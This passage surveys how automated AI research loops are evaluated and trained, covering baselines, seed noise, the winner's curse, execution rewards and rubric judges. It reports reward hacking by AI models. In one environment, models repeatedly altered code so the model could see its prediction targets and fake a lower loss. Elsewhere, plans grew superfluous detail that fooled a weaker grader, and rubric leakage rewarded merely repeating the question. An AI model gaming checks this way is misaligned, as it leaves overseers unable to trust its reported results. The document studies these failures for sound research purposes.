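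A new method can also win because its competitor ran with bad settings. Inventors of new optimizers had often claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They found that in a widely copied recipe, changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. An inventor who used the untuned recipe as a baseline could therefore report a twofold speedup for an optimizer that was no faster than a well-tuned AdamW. After they tuned each optimizer separately, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

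Unequal computing time has a similar effect. In *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a system that builds machine learning models automatically beat its two competitors on 57.1% of 513 datasets, but it sometimes ran longer than they did. On the datasets where it used no more time than one or both of them, its win rate was between 43% and 49%. The paper presents these figures as a diagnosis, not a corrected result, because those datasets may also differ in difficulty.

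In an automated loop, one inaccurate baseline affects every comparison. Suppose the loop tests 80 useless ideas, each of which normally has a 5% chance of passing, so about 4 pass. If the developers measured the baseline only once and it came out one standard deviation too low, about 21 (26%) would pass. Fixing this would require rerunning the baseline, because new runs of the ideas would still be compared with the same low score.

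Good ideas can fail because of the code that implements them. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that code for one model's ideas ran successfully 84% of the time when the same model wrote it, but 42% when another model did.

Code that runs can still misrepresent the idea. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, fixed the written descriptions of four ideas per task and had coding agents implement each one several times from scratch, for a total of 3,048 attempts on 31 small classification tasks. In their largest set of experiments, the accuracy of programs that followed the same description had a standard deviation of about one point. Between 69% and 83% of programs got exactly the same score with all three seeds, so rerunning one program would have missed most of the uncertainty about the idea.

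Bugs can also cause false positives. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in evaluation code that produced perfect validation scores regardless of the data. The bug ruined the rest of the search because no real improvement could beat those scores.

### Choosing the best of many ideas

Suppose a developer tests 80 useless ideas once each, as many as in some of Si and colleagues' batches. If the errors are normally distributed, the best idea will look about 2.4 standard deviations better than the baseline on average. There is a 98% chance that at least one idea passes a test with a 5% false positive rate. Each measurement is unbiased, but picking the highest favours lucky ideas, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

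If the ideas also differ in real quality, with a standard deviation of s, only part of the winner's apparent advantage over the average idea is real:

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

When s is half of σ, this fraction is 20%. The idea that scores best out of 80 then looks 2.7σ better than the average idea, five times its real advantage of about 0.5σ.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied this effect in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if its score improves. When a loop reused the same 16 evaluation questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Some of the improvement was real. On one classification task, a small model gained 13.7 points with 16 questions and 24.2 with 256. On school mathematics, no version of the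 loop gained more than 3.1 points.

A final check on fresh questions needs few evaluations. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions, which took a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. The check removed the average exaggeration in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Inside the loop, choosing a rewrite on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half did no better than always keeping the top scorer. With 16 questions, this split leaves only eight for each decision.

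Candidates selected for their high scores can also score lower on new seeds. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), an evolutionary search selected three finalists using three seeds per task, and all three scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower on ten new seeds. That fits the winner's curse, but the finalists from a random search all scored higher on retesting, so the change of seeds may also explain some of the difference.

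Reusing a validation set can still be better than letting each candidate choose its own. Hambardzumyan and colleagues built agents that enter machine learning competitions. When the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, their average percentile rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With a fixed validation set, hidden labels and outside scoring, their average rank rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. Selecting the final entry on data used throughout the search worked almost as well as selecting it on untouched data. They therefore attribute the lack of improvement in the first setup to noisy evaluation, not overfitting. The second setup removed both lucky data splits and faulty scoring, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

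### Replication and shared bias

Suppose 5% of 1,000 ideas are good, and an experiment has a power of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05. If researchers test each idea once, they accept 40 of the 50 good ideas and about 48 of the 950 useless ones, so 46% of the accepted ideas are good. If they then run an independent experiment on each accepted idea, 32 good ones and about 2 useless ones pass, and the good share rises to 93%. By the odds rule, each experiment an idea passes multiplies the odds that it is good by 16. The replications add only 88 experiments to the original 1,000, but they reject eight more good ideas.

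This depends on the errors being independent. Suppose all 48 useless ideas passed because of the same badly tuned baseline, and the replications use that baseline again. All 48 pass a second time, but only 32 of the 40 good ideas do, so the good share falls from 46% to 40%. If half of the false positives come from the baseline and half from luck, the good share rises to only 56%. Further replications with the same baseline would then lower it, because the useless ideas that the baseline lets through would keep passing while some good ideas failed.

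A useful replication therefore has to change whatever might be causing the bias, for example by retuning the baseline, rewriting the code or using other data. Ning and colleagues rewrote the code. On a final test, the programs they had originally selected beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 points with one type of coding agent and 0.80 with another. New implementations of the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks account for much of the difference between the original and new programs, and on the median task there was almost none.

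Replicating a published result takes judgement as well as computation, because papers omit details. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, built 310 tasks in which an agent has to reproduce a figure from a paper without seeing it. The agent gets 60 minutes on one-seventh of a data-centre processor, and has to design a faithful smaller experiment if the original is too large. A failure could mean that the paper is wrong, that the agent guessed a missing detail incorrectly, or that the effect does not appear at the smaller scale.

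### From small models to large ones

Wen and colleagues also tested how well results on small models carry over to larger ones. They measured an optimizer's speedup by estimating how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error. The fastest optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. They predicted by extrapolating from their runs that Muon, one of the best at small scale, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

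This decline is in dispute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that Muon's family of optimizers keeps its advantage if developers adjust the settings properly as models grow. If so, part of the decline could come from a tuning error that appears only in large models, and the negative result would be false. Results also depend on conditions other than model size. Wen and colleagues report that a benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked two other optimizers above Muon, and they attribute most of the disagreement to the benchmark's smaller amount of text per update.

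The remaining speedup of 1.1 times also shows why the choice of metric matters. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but a lower average score on ten benchmarks (66.98 versus 67.15). The speedup is also measured in data rather than time. Muon and similar optimizers need extra computation at each step, which good code can reduce to under 10%, but an overhead close to that limit would cancel nearly all of the gain. Running more seeds would give a more precise estimate of the speedup but would not show whether it is useful.

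### The cost of a reliable check

Researchers save computation by using small models, stopping runs early or extrapolating from smaller runs to larger ones. The savings allow more runs, which reduces random error, but each method may introduce bias. With the computation needed for one large run, a developer might do 50 small ones and precisely estimate an effect that disappears at full size.

Stopping early is risky because the learning rate usually falls towards the end of training. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times during this phase, so the optimizer that leads halfway through may not finish best. Longer training can also change the ranking. Muon was the best optimizer at moderate amounts of data per parameter, but two others overtook it at larger amounts. Running more seeds of a short test would not have revealed this.

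Extrapolation uses a scaling law, a formula fitted to results at several smaller sizes. To predict the best value h of a setting for a model with N parameters and D units of training data, Wen and colleagues used

$$h(N,D)=\alpha N^{-A}D^{-B}+\beta$$

They fitted the four constants α, β, A and B to 12 combinations of model size and data. A full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters then improved on the loss from the predicted settings by only 0.003, which is impressive for a model a little over twice as large as any in the fit. Their forecast for Muon at 7 billion parameters is much less secure, because it concerns a small difference between two losses at almost six times the size of the largest model they trained.

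Another way to reduce the number of tests is to test every idea once and retest only the top few. Ning and colleagues compared two ways of choosing among four ideas. The first tested five implementations of each idea, for a total of 20. The second tested one implementation of each, then four more of each of the top two, for a total of 12. With one type of agent, the chosen idea fell short of the best one by an average of 0.27 points with 20 implementations, 0.32 with 12, and 0.41 with four (one per idea). With the other type, 20 implementations were no better than four. These differences are small and uncertain, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from retesting close competitors.

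Developers also have to decide whether to repeat a program with new seeds or to write the program again. For a fixed budget, Ning and colleagues give the best number of seeds per implementation as

$$K^*=\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_M}\sqrt{\frac{c_M}{c_R}}$$

where σ_R is the standard deviation between seeds, σ_M is the standard deviation between implementations, c_R is the cost of a run and c_M is the cost of writing an implementation. In their experiments, one seed per implementation was best. For large models, a run costs far more than writing the code, so the formula favours new code for each run even more strongly, unless seeds cause much more variation than implementations do.

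Retesting finalists suits a search that keeps only its best ideas. GRPO learns from the score of every idea in a group, so making its rewards reliable takes much more compute. In the earlier example, a single pass over the research problems took 80,000 processor-hours. Running each experiment 13 times, enough to detect an improvement as large as the noise, would take more than a million, not counting the baselines. Since random errors mostly slow a loop down, developers may do better to train on single noisy runs and use the saved compute for occasional full-size tests with retuned baselines and new code. These tests can expose a bias that the training runs share.

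## Training and searching on the results of executed ideas

An execution reward is a training reward that comes from implementing a research idea, running the experiment and recording the metric. In January 2026, Si and colleagues at Stanford published one of the most detailed public tests of such rewards. They used the same kind of experiment both to guide a search by models with fixed parameters and to train a model with GRPO.

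### From an idea to a score

The model that proposes ideas, called the ideator, receives a working program and a request to improve it. It describes an idea in ordinary language, and three pieces of software turn that idea into a score. The implementer asks a language model to write the code changes. It requests ten versions at once, allows up to two revisions of any version that does not fit the existing code, and passes on the first that fits. The scheduler works out what hardware the experiment needs and submits the job. The worker runs the experiment on GPUs and uploads the results. An idea whose program crashes scores zero.

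Si and colleagues built two research environments. In the nanoGPT environment, the program trains a 124-million-parameter language model on web text for 25 minutes on eight GPUs. The reward is 1 divided by the model's loss on unseen text. In the GRPO environment, the program trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, and the reward is the highest validation accuracy that the model reaches within a fixed time. (GRPO therefore has two roles in this study. It is the method that these ideas are supposed to improve, and it is also the method that later trains the ideator.)

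Both environments needed protection against false scores. Several times during early development, models changed the program so that the language model could see the text it was supposed to predict, which lowers the loss without improving the model. The researchers then locked the evaluation settings and made the trained model predict one token at a time. In the GRPO environment, they put the validation code in a separate file that the implementer could not read or change. These measures make the score harder to fake, but the researchers did not test whether the winning ideas also work in larger models or on other data.

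### What the search found

The search ran for ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round in the GRPO environment and 80 in the nanoGPT environment. In the first round, the ideator generated new ideas from scratch. In the second, half of the requests gave it earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline and asked it to combine their strengths. The other half gave it a random selection of earlier ideas and asked for something completely different. The share of requests for combinations grew in later rounds.

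In the GRPO environment, the best program reached 69.4% accuracy, against 48.0% for the baseline. The best student in a Stanford graduate course that set the same problem reached 68.8%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 found this program early on by replacing GRPO with a simpler algorithm that has no cap on its updates and then tuning the settings.

In the nanoGPT environment, Claude Opus 4.5 changed the model's architecture and settings and averaged the parameters during training. The best program from its search reached a loss of 3.28 in 19.7 minutes, 1.8 times as fast as the baseline, which took 35.9 minutes. The best human entry on a public leaderboard had already reached that loss in 2.1 minutes, about 17 times as fast as the baseline.

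The feedback helped. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as the ideator, three rounds of search found better programs than sampling the same number of ideas independently. But only Opus kept improving over the ten rounds, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

Some of the 69.4% is probably luck, because it is the highest score among 500 ideas, on validation questions that the search used throughout. A later search on the same task, described in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), suggests that most of the gain is real. It raised validation accuracy from about 52.7% to 71.9%. On separate test questions, its best program averaged 68.0% over five seeds, compared with 47.8% for the initial program. So the task allows gains of about 20 points, though *The Agentic Scientist* didn't test the winning program from the Stanford search.

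### What training did to the ideas

Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, a smaller model than those used in the search. They gave it the same prompt every time, which contained the baseline program and a request to improve it. In each epoch the model generated a group of ideas, 128 in the nanoGPT environment and 256 in the GRPO environment. The training method, also GRPO, compared the rewards within each group.

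Average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 epochs in the nanoGPT environment, and average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 epochs in the GRPO environment. The best reward per epoch fluctuated in both without a clear upward trend.

Much of the increase in the average could have come from programs crashing less often. The baseline's loss of 3.255 corresponds to a reward of 0.307. If every idea that ran had only matched the baseline, a rise in the share of ideas that ran from 63% to 80% would have produced the reported averages.

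The ideas also became much less varied. At the start, 51 of the 128 nanoGPT ideas were one of two simple changes, either replacing the RMSNorm component with an older alternative, LayerNorm, or averaging the model's parameters over the course of training. By epoch 68, these two changes made up 119 of the 128 ideas.

The researchers attribute this to GRPO favouring ideas that were easy to implement. The ideator writes out its reasoning before answering, and ideas crashed more often when they followed long reasoning than when they followed short reasoning. The researchers suspect that longer reasoning leads to more complex ideas. The reasoning quickly became shorter during training.

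The size of the rewards supports this explanation. The best program from the search had a loss of 3.1407, which gives a reward of 0.318, only 0.011 more than the baseline's. A crash gets 0.307 less than the baseline. In a group where 63% of ideas match the baseline and the rest crash, an idea that matches the baseline has an advantage of 0.76, and one as good as the search's best would have an advantage of 0.84. GRPO would reinforce a major improvement only slightly more than a trivial change that runs.

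Si and colleagues tried three remedies in the GRPO environment:

- They added ideas and results from the previous epoch to the prompt, so that it varied. The reward did not improve noticeably.
- They rewarded longer answers. The reasoning stopped getting shorter, but the total reward did not rise.
- They penalised ideas that shared many words with those of the previous epoch. The ideas stayed about as varied as before, and the reward rose roughly as it had without the penalty.

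All three runs were stopped early, so they are weak evidence against the remedies. The penalty for repetition may have been promising, since it kept the ideas varied without obviously lowering the average reward. A longer run could have shown whether that variety led to a higher maximum reward.

Papers from other groups have since reported similar narrowing, including *REI* (2026), which trains a model to propose changes to recommender systems, and *Beneath the Diff* (2026), which studies automated research loops that edit code.

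### Thousands of experiments against millions of proof searches

In the nanoGPT environment, one epoch of training runs 128 experiments on eight GPUs each. This uses 1,024 GPUs for up to 25 minutes, or at most about 430 GPU-hours. Training for 68 epochs tests 8,704 ideas and uses at most about 29,000 GPU-hours, or 3.3 GPU-hours per idea.

BFS-Prover-V2, the theorem prover described earlier, runs about ten million proof searches in a single round, more than 1,100 times the number of experiments in the whole nanoGPT training run. Ten million nanoGPT experiments would take about 33 million GPU-hours, or almost four years on the same 1,024 GPUs.

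Proof searches also require compute. GPT-f's took about a quarter of a GPU-hour each in 2020, on older hardware. But a successful search produces a valid proof, which is a more reliable result than the single noisy measurement from a nanoGPT experiment.

The number of different problems also matters. A proof of one theorem rarely proves another, so a prover given millions of theorems can't succeed by repeating the same proof. The ideator in the nanoGPT environment had only one problem, and two safe answers were enough to earn a good average reward. More experiments on the same problem would not have changed that.

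These experiments also use little compute by the standards of machine learning research. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 experiment records totaling over 171,000 GPU-hours, or about 66 GPU-hours each. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) cites the cost of real experiments as a reason to train on predicted results instead.

### Keeping the best result with a fixed model

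A search with fixed model parameters needs far fewer experiments than training, because it only has to find one good result. It stores its attempts and returns the best, so its best score can never fall. Any improvement is kept in the stored programs and notes, not in the model. Training changes the model's probabilities, so it can influence what the model proposes next, even on a new problem. It can also make the model less likely to propose a good but risky idea.

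Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a search of this kind. According to *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), it stores past attempts and uses them to write new prompts for a model whose parameters do not change. AlphaEvolve can improve programs that are useful for training models, but the model that proposes the improvements doesn't learn from them.

Another example is autoresearch, a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. An agent edits a single training script, runs it for five minutes on one GPU and reads the validation loss in bits per byte. It keeps the edit if the loss has fallen and otherwise reverts it. In one run of 126 experiments, the loss fell from 0.998 to 0.970. The largest gain came from halving the amount of text per update, which allowed more updates in five minutes. The run took only about 10 GPU-hours.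 Because the agent keeps any edit with a lower loss, it will also keep some that lowered the loss by chance.

Agents can carry notes from one task to the next without training. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), agents with such notes often found good solutions faster, but most did not end up with better ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained an average of 7.6 points in final performance. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.4 gained less than half a point, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 lost almost a point. *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* (Jaiswal, 2026) reports preliminary results on six tasks with 40 attempts each. Notes helped on four tasks, made almost no difference on nanoGPT and hurt on one.

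### Training a model to find one record result

Training can also be a way of searching. In TTT-Discover (TTT stands for test-time training), Yuksekgonul and colleagues train a model on a single problem and keep the best solution it produces during training. They do not need the trained model afterwards.

Since only the best solution matters, they replace the average reward with an objective that favours the highest rewards:

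$$\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta R}\bigr],\qquad w=\frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]}$$

Here R is an output's reward, w is its weight in the update and β is a positive number. When β is small, the method behaves much like ordinary training on the average, and as β grows, the best outputs dominate. In the nanoGPT example, a β of 200 would give the search's best program about nine times the weight of one that only matched the baseline, whereas their GRPO advantages differ by about a tenth. Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjust β during training because a large value makes early updates unstable and a small one gives too weak a signal later. They also start new attempts from promising earlier solutions.

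A run has 50 steps of 512 attempts and costs about $500 with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has released. As a control, the researchers also took the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the untrained model. The benefit of training varied by problem:

| Problem | Best human result | Best of 25,600 untrained attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (upper bound, lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
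| TriMul GPU program on an H100 (microseconds, lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |

Sampling without training already beat AlphaEvolve's bound of 0.380924 on the Erdős problem. On TriMul, an operation used to predict protein structures, sampling alone fell far short of the human record, and training was needed to beat it. TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve on another mathematical inequality and did not significantly beat the best human program in a second GPU competition.

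These results have better outside support than most in this field. A mathematician at Sapienza University of Rome reviewed the mathematical constructions, which anyone can verify by evaluating a formula at a finite number of points. The organisers of the GPU competition reviewed the TriMul program, and its H100 time comes from their official leaderboard. They warned that the program's reduced numerical precision, which the competition allowed, could cause instability in full workloads.

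Precise scores are important to this success, because the exponential weight rewards a lucky measurement as strongly as a real improvement. A mathematical bound has no measurement noise and repeated timings of a program have little, but the result of a short training run may have a lot. TTT-Discover's results therefore don't show that the same objective would work on noisy machine learning experiments.

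*HarnessTTT* (2026) trains one model to write harnesses for another, whose parameters stay fixed. A harness is the code and instructions around a model, such as its prompts and tools. With a 9-billion-parameter model working on the Erdős problem, HarnessTTT reached a bound of 0.380919, which is better than the human result but not as good as TTT-Discover's.

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches. Its system first improves the harness, then trains the model when progress stalls. On TriMul, changes to the harness alone achieved a time of 12,483 microseconds, and training reduced it to 1,017. But in the TTT-Discover study, the best of 25,600 attempts by the same base model without training took 5,390 microseconds, so the harness-only result is a weak baseline. The training phase also used extra computation, and the comparison doesn't show what a longer search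 would have achieved with it.

Another of SIA's results has a more basic problem. The model wrote programs to classify Chinese criminal cases, and their accuracy rose from 50.0% to 70.1% after training. But according to the paper, the training runs scored these programs on the same test set used to report accuracy, so the model may have adapted to those particular cases. Hebbar and colleagues acknowledge a general risk that the harness and model will both adapt to weaknesses in a fixed verifier, and they report no outside check.

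### Training on autoresearch

Karpathy's script has also become a test for training with execution rewards, because each experiment is so short. Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, claim that an agent trained with PPO reached 2.681 bits per byte after a night of experiments, compared with 2.734 for an untrained agent. Several details make this hard to believe:

- The paper says that its agent is a fine-tuned version of Claude Sonnet 4, whose parameters Anthropic has not released, and lists "Claude AI" of "Deepmind" as an author.
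- The abstract mentions about 300 overnight experiments, while the table of results has 101.
- One version of the reward formula penalises improvement.
- All the scores are well over twice the roughly 1.0 bits per byte that others report on autoresearch.

The paper also includes a proof of convergence, but the proof's main step is that the best score so far never gets worse, which is also true of random guessing. The untrained agent used a different model, so comparing the two agents would not isolate the effect of training even if the numbers are accurate. Until someone reproduces these results, they should not count as evidence that the method works.

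*RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* (2026), a small independent project by Silen Naihin and Kion Fallah, is more informative, partly because it reports its failures. They trained Qwen3-14B on the outcomes of autoresearch experiments. Their main method, SDPO, shows the result of an attempt to a copy of the model and trains the original to imitate the copy's better-informed predictions. They then took 50 proposals each from the trained and untrained models, with and without earlier results in the prompt. The unmodified script scored 1.056.

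| Model | Earlier results in prompt | Average bits per byte | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No | 1.122 | 1.032 |
| Trained | No | 1.060 | 1.028 |
| Untrained | Yes | 1.066 | 1.038 |
| Trained | Yes | 1.071 | 1.023 |

Without earlier results in the prompt, training greatly improved the average but barely changed the best, much as in the nanoGPT environment. With earlier results, the best improved more and the average got slightly worse. Each best score comes from a single attempt out of 50, so these differences may be partly luck. The trained model's average proposal was still slightly worse than leaving the script unchanged.

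In Naihin and Fallah's self-reported results, using a stronger model helped more than training did. Claude Opus 4.6, with no training on the task and no earlier results, averaged 1.036 and reached 1.015 at best. By step 100, only about 10% of the trained model's proposals were new, even though its feedback favored new edits over repeats. When Naihin and Fallah added a tree search to their GRPO version, its best result beat SDPO's, and they suggest that the structure of the search may matter more than the training algorithm.

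*Large Discovery Models* (August 2026) puts a trained model inside a search that keeps its progress. In 80 rounds of autoresearch with written reasoning, a fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model reached 0.9788 bits per byte, compared with 0.9825 for the original model. That difference is small enough for seed noise to matter. The gap was much larger when neither model wrote out its reasoning, with scores of 0.9829 for the fine-tuned model and 0.9965 for the original.

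### Does the training carry over to new problems?

A developer who wants only one better script has little reason to train a model when a search takes less compute. The case for training depends on whether the model improves on research problems it has not seen. *MLExpert* (2026) lists several systems that train machine learning agents on execution feedback, but notes that most train them on single steps or parts of a larger workflow.

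In July 2026, the software engineer Dan Austin released ai-trains-ai, a project in which one model learns to plan the training of another. The planner chooses a small base model, writes training data and a reward, and sets the training options. The plan then runs once on a GPU, and the resulting model is scored on a hidden test. According to *AI Trains AI*, an article about the project, the planner was trained with GRPO for 54 steps. It first learned to submit plans that ran, and the trained models improved only later. The share of plans that used the larger of two base models also rose from 42% to 95%, which was sensible but not much of a research insight.

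On a task it was not trained on, the planner's average score over ten attempts rose from 0.399 to 0.545 by step 34, then fell to 0.492 by step 54. With so few attempts, neither the rise nor the fall is certain. Outsiders cannot fully replicate the project.

In an earlier version, a detector that should have supplied 40% of the reward for the small models never worked, because the scoring code looked for a function's name in the wrong place. The reward curve rose anyway. Austin discarded those models, fixed the scoring and started again.

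The most encouraging evidence of transfer is from November. *Scientist World* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples from earlier research attempts, after removing fabricated results, and then trained it with GRPO on 1,500 ideas that already had scores. The developers then asked the model for ideas on ten papers it had not seen in training, and GPT-5.6 Sol implemented every idea under the same conditions. On the project's own scale, the median implemented idea scored 41 before training, 84 after fine-tuning and 106 after GRPO.

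Unlike the nanoGPT result, this one was measured on new problems. The score is also the median of ideas that the implementer carried out, so a lower crash rate is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Training took far fewer resources because GRPO reused old scores instead of running new experiments. But the median doesn't show whether the best ideas improved, and about two-thirds of the gain came from imitating earlier attempts. The project also trained on a fixed collection of results, so it would have to run new experiments in every round to continue as a self-training loop.

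## Judges and rubrics as the filter

A judge can assess a research plan in seconds without running any code, and it can consider things that a single metric leaves out, such as whether the proposed baselines are fair. But its assessment of an untested plan is only a prediction of what the research would achieve, and training on such predictions can teach a model to write plans that merely look good.

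### How a judgement becomes a reward

The simplest reward is a single score from the judge, say from 1 to 10, and training favours outputs with high scores. These scores are often too coarse to be useful, since GRPO gets no training signal when eight outputs for the same prompt all get a 7.

A judge can also compare two outputs and pick the better one. Developers can train a reward model on many such choices by assuming that output A beats output B with probability

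$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model learns. A lead of one point then means that A wins 73% of the time. Other methods skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, making the preferred output more probable relative to the other.

With a rubric, the judge checks a list of criteria for the specific task, and a formula combines the verdicts. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the criteria from a reference answer, labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives it a weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

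$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Negative weights are for things the output should avoid. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for tuning the baseline, 3 for using several seeds and −2 for claiming unmeasured results. A plan that tunes the baseline, uses one seed and claims no unmeasured results scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

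Rubrics can also supplement an automatic check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the final answer is correct. The advantage of rubrics in training doesn't seem to depend only on accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports that a judge with a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better models.

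### Grading with privileged information

A model that can't write a good research plan may still be able to grade one if developers give it privileged information, which the model writing the plan doesn't see. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) takes this information from published papers. One of its tasks is to design a system that improves the documentation of software tools by observing how language models use them. A criterion from the source paper is that the system should compare successive versions of the documentation to decide when to stop revising it. The grader only has to check whether the plan includes this comparison, which the planner had to think of itself.

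Privileged information can also come from web searches and competing reports. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) train a model to write research reports using web searches. The model that writes the rubrics gets documents from these searches and several competing reports, so it can check facts and compare the reports' strengths. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, *Checking the Checkers* reports a score of 35.9 for training with rubrics based on reference answers and 32.0 for training with rubrics written without them.

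Proofs are also easier to check than to find, but Lean accepts any valid proof, including one nobody expected. A rubric from a single paper mostly describes that paper's solution, so a plan with a different, better approach can lose marks. Goel and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for features that any valid plan must have. Experts later rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, so the other 16% could penalise a good plan unfairly.

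### Training on 6,872 research goals

Goel and colleagues wanted to train a model to plan research without running experiments. They drew 6,872 goals from machine learning papers accepted at two leading conferences, one goal per paper, so the problems came from human researchers, as they did for most of the theorem provers. One language model wrote the goals, criteria and reference solutions, and another selected the best ten criteria for each goal.

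The planner was Qwen3-30B, and a frozen copy of the same model graded its plans. For each criterion, the grader had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific or using cost and effort efficiently, and list any that it violated. A criterion counted as satisfied only if the list was empty. The reward was the share of satisfied criteria, minus one if the plan exceeded 750 words or lacked the required markers. Without a word limit, the plans had grown much longer, because a longer plan is likely to meet more criteria and judges tend to favour length. GRPO then compared eight plans for each goal.

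The researchers chose this method after tests on a smaller, 4-billion-parameter planner, with Claude 4 Sonnet as an independent grader. Training with the rubrics raised the share of satisfied criteria from 12.0% to 29.7%. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions instead lowered the share to 3.4%, because the model copied their style but ignored explicit requirements. When either the task-specific criteria or the general guidelines were removed from the reward, rubric training reached only about 20%.

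For the final evaluation, 25 machine learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained 30-billion-parameter models on 100 new goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, and each had 45 minutes per judgement. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of judgements and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's.

The experts were unanimous on only 33 goals, preferring the trained model on 31 and the untrained one on 2. If each expert had independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model on every goal, the expected numbers would be about 34 and 3, ignoring ties. So training seems to have improved the plans on average, but the experts showed little sign of agreeing on which ones it had improved.

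The experts' disagreement also makes it harder to assess the model judges. Goel and colleagues compared the experts' majority verdicts with those of a jury of three leading models and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both groups preferred the trained model for 70% of goals, they would agree on 58% of goals by chance, and this kappa would mean agreement on about 70%. That is modest, though even an excellent jury might not agree much more often with such noisy human verdicts.

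The jury's average scores may still be informative. A model trained only on medical goals improved by 15% on machine learning goals, according to those scores. It had evidently learned something general about research plans, but this could be thoroughness or just a style that judges score highly.

The experts usually considered the trained model's plans sounder (72.5%) and more likely to lead to good results (73.4%), but only 43.7% of judgements favoured them as clearer to carry out and 36.4% as more feasible. The self-grading did not detect these weaknesses. During training, the frozen copy rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated them as less and less efficient.

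From about step 120, the two graders' overall scores also diverged. The self-graded score kept rising, but Claude's scores no longer improved. Later plans contained superfluous details that may have fooled the weaker grader. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100. They needed a stronger model to decide when to stop training, though not to compute the training reward. They say that developers of the most capable model, who would have no stronger model to consult, would need human experts instead.

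Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts were only predicting that the trained model's plans would lead to better results. The experiment was also a single training run with a fixed grader, not repeated rounds.

### Criteria that repeat the question

Some rubrics reward a plan for repeating the goal. The goal about tool documentation says that the system should be fully automated, and one of its rubric criteria repeats this requirement. A planner can satisfy that criterion by calling its system "fully automated" without explaining how it would work.

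Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, asked a language model which criteria it could infer from the question alone. By this measure, 31% of the criteria in Goel and colleagues' machine learning data leaked, compared with 3.7% in Wang and colleagues' own collection of 20,000 tasks. To avoid leakage, Wang and colleagues write each question from a paper's goal and background, and base the reference answer on its method and experimental design. They keep the criteria that matter most for that answer.

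Some repetition is legitimate, because a good plan has to meet the constraints in the question. The experts in Goel and colleagues' study favoured the trained model most strongly, at 77.1%, for addressing the stated requirements. But because of the leakage, a model can earn part of its rubric score by reading the question carefully rather than by planning research.

Wang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on their tasks and compared it with one trained on RubricHub Science, a collection of scientific questions with a leakage rate of 17%. A judge picked the first model's plans as the best 58.1% of the time, the second's 28.2% and the untrained model's 13.7%. The two collections differ in other ways, so lower leakage may not explain the result.

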